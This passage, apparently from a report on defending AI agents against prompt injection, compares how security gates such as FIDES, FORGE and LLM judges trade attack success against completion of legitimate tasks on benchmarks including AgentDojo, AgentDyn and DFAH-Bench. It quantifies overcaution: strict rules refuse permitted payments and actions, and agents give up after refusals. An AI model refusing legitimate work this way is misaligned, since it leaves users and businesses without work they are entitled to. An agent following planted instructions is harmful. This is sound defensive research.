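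In the travel tests, most of GPT-4o's losses were avoidable, and o1's completion rate was 27 points higher. In the workspace tests, turning on the checks lowered the o1 agent's completion rate from 77.5% to 64.5%. Only 5% of those tasks are data-dependent, so most of the drop probably came from o1 opening variables unnecessarily.

Across all 97 tasks, the percentages translate into roughly these numbers of failures:

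| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent without checks | 18 | 19 |
| FIDES with checks | 47 | 37 |
| Failures the rule could explain, at most | 20 | 20 |
| Remaining failures | 27 | 17 |

These totals suggest that most of the failures with GPT-4o were not intended, although Costa and colleagues write that most of those they inspected were. Even if the rule made every data-dependent task fail, that would explain only 20 of the 47 failures. With o1, the remaining 17 failures are about as many as the basic agent had without any checks, so the rule accounts for almost all of the extra failures with FIDES. These figures are approximate because agents completed a few data-dependent tasks by guessing or by correctly doing nothing.

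Better models can reduce the number of legitimate tasks that fail because the agent confuses variable names, opens variables unnecessarily or gives up after a refusal. But when the next step is written only in untrusted text and the rule forbids acting on it, even a better model can't complete the task unless the company changes the rule, finds a trusted source for the information or has someone endorse it.

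### What a narrower rule recovers

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two rules on AgentDojo with the same gate, called FORGE, and the same model, GPT-4o. The strict rule refuses consequential calls once the context contains untrusted text. The narrower rule checks whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source. In all three configurations below, the program repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which itself makes attacks less effective:

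| Rule | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.9 s |
| Strict rule | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.2 s |
| Narrower rule | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.7 s |

The narrower rule almost doubled the completion rate with little loss of security. Counting only attacks that took effect, the researchers found success rates of 0.3% under the strict rule and 0.2% under the narrower one. The strict rule comes from FIDES, but the agent here did not hide text in variables, so its 33.2% completion rate is comparable to that of the basic agent with checks, not the full FIDES system.

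How much a gate reduces task completion also depends on how often attacks occur. Without attacks, the narrower rule lowered completion by 21 percentage points. Under attack, it lowered completion by only 9 points, because planted text also stopped the agent without a gate from finishing many tasks. Most companies are closer to the attack-free case, since few of their documents contain attacks.

The strict rule also took the longest, even though it let the agent do the least. Agents often try again after a refusal, and each attempt needs another call to the model.

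### Results with newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the few results with newer models suggest that strict checks prevent less legitimate work. For instance, Prudentia completed 72.7% of tasks with GPT-5 and no human help, not far below the roughly 79% of AgentDojo tasks that are data-independent.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a different gate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairs of user tasks and attacks. Task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gate refused every action that needed approval, and still fell by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. In a separate test, the researchers inserted the attackers' tool calls directly into runs of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Despite the gate, 18 attacks succeeded in 609 cases, though none leaked data.

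A gate can also help an agent finish its work. FORGE's developers tested it on a simulated airline help desk with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They turned the airline's written policies, such as the conditions for cancelling a booking, into rules for the gate to enforce. When the gate refused a call, it returned the reason to the agent. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 points, while Gemini lost 1.5. In a similar test on a retail help desk, the average rose by only about one point.

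These tests involved no attacks, and an agent that broke the airline's policy would often have failed the task anyway, so a refusal was useful feedback. A refusal to pay Harlow Print's new account is less useful, because the agent cannot find a permitted way to pay it without someone's help.

### Why older tests may understate the cost

AgentDojo's tasks are shorter and more predictable than much real work. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan. This is fewer than the 20 or so data-dependent tasks because a fixed plan can handle many of those with a branch or a loop.

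AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. They take an average of 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and all require replanning. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first. A defence can score well on AgentDojo by ignoring every instruction in outside text, but doing so on AgentDyn makes the agent fail.

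Li and colleagues tested ten defences and found that almost all of them either let through too many attacks or blocked too much legitimate work. Agents completed far fewer tasks under systems that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL. They completed almost none under two filters that try to detect planted instructions, because the filters could not tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. The tests used GPT-4o, so a current model might complete more tasks, but a fixed plan still cannot include a step that nobody could have foreseen.

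Longer tasks also give labels more time to spread. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of agents passing information to each other, with no language model involved. It measured the share of tool calls that produced sensitive data or ran after the agent had received some. For most ways of connecting the agents, the gap between how far the label spread and how far the task required it to spread widened as tasks grew from 4 to 20 calls.

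How the agents were connected made a modest difference. In one test with five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, sending everything through a central coordinator exposed about 5 percentage points more calls to the label than direct links did. Using more agents also limits the spread, but linking them all directly takes 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20, and the company has to monitor each one. Even the best arrangement did not prevent the loss, and because the simulation contained no language model, better planning could not have reduced it either, as long as the label never came off.

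### DFAH-Bench

A banking study measured permission, completion and cost separately. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, used a simulated bank where an agent serves customers by following written policies. The benchmark first appeared in July 2026, and Khatchadourian added the banking study in September. The agent ran on DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and attempted 90 tasks three times under each of three arrangements:

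- Fixed software checked only the form of each call, for example whether its arguments were valid.
- A language model also judged whether the evidence justified the action.
- Jev, the model that picks from a list of options, made that judgement instead.

Both judges could allow an action, block it or, if evidence was missing, mark it for review. For example, a judge should block a referral bonus if the offer has expired, but mark it for review if the agent has not established today's date. After a refusal, the agent could propose at most two further actions, and a third refusal ended the run.

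With form checks alone, the agent succeeded in 121 of 260 runs with a known outcome, or 46.5%. It succeeded in 30.8% with the language-model judge and 26.6% with Jev. The few runs with unknown outcomes could not change this order.

In a separate test, Khatchadourian gave both judges invented cases with known answers:

| | Language-model judge | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions allowed | 106 of 106 | 67 of 107 |
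| Forbidden actions allowed | 2 of 103 | 0 of 106 |
| Actions allowed with evidence missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |

Jev did best on forbidden actions, but it also refused more than a third of the permitted actions and allowed a third of the actions that lacked evidence. The language-model judge had perfect recall in this test, yet the agent it supervised completed far fewer tasks than the agent with form checks alone.

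A size limit seems to explain much of the loss. The gate refused any action whose accompanying record exceeded 90,000 bytes, without consulting the judge. As a result, the language-model judge gave a valid decision on only 70.3% of the actions that needed one, and Jev on 73.8%. With the language-model judge, 71 runs ended after a third refusal, and in 67 of them the judge had seen none of the refused actions. Nobody knows how many of those runs would have succeeded with a higher limit, but fixing this kind of loss requires neither a better model nor a weaker security rule.

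Jev also cost an average of 0.43 US cents less per run on the tasks with complete results. But a run that stops early needs fewer model calls, so part of the saving may reflect unfinished work. The figures also exclude the cost of human review, because no one handled the actions marked for review. A bank with staff to review them might complete more tasks at a higher cost.

The study can't show how much of the lost work should have gone ahead, because it includes no independent judgement of whether each refused action was correct. Some refusals may have prevented mistakes.

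### Who bears the loss

The people who choose a gate may not be the ones affected by its mistakes. If the gate delays a genuine payment, Harlow Print waits for its money and the employee has to deal with the complaint, while the security team may see only that the gate has stopped another suspicious call.

Average recall can also hide that a check blocks some kinds of legitimate work more than others. A gate that allows payments only to registered accounts may have perfect recall for established suppliers and zero recall for new ones. If 5% of the company's payments go to new suppliers, overall recall is still 95%. A company should therefore measure recall separately for each kind of supplier and task.

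People inconvenienced by a check may also avoid it, like the Claude Code users who switched off permission requests. Test suites do not measure this, because a simulated user cannot give up on the system and pay the invoices by hand.

In the invented example, suppose employees turn the gate off for a quarter of the agents' work because they find 500 refusals a month intolerable. If attacks are spread evenly, the gate with 95% recall stops seven or eight of the ten attacks. A gate with 99.5% recall that misses one attack but stays on stops nine. The company could also make the strict rule mandatory for payments and edits to the supplier register, and let employees choose a more lenient one for drafts and calendar entries.
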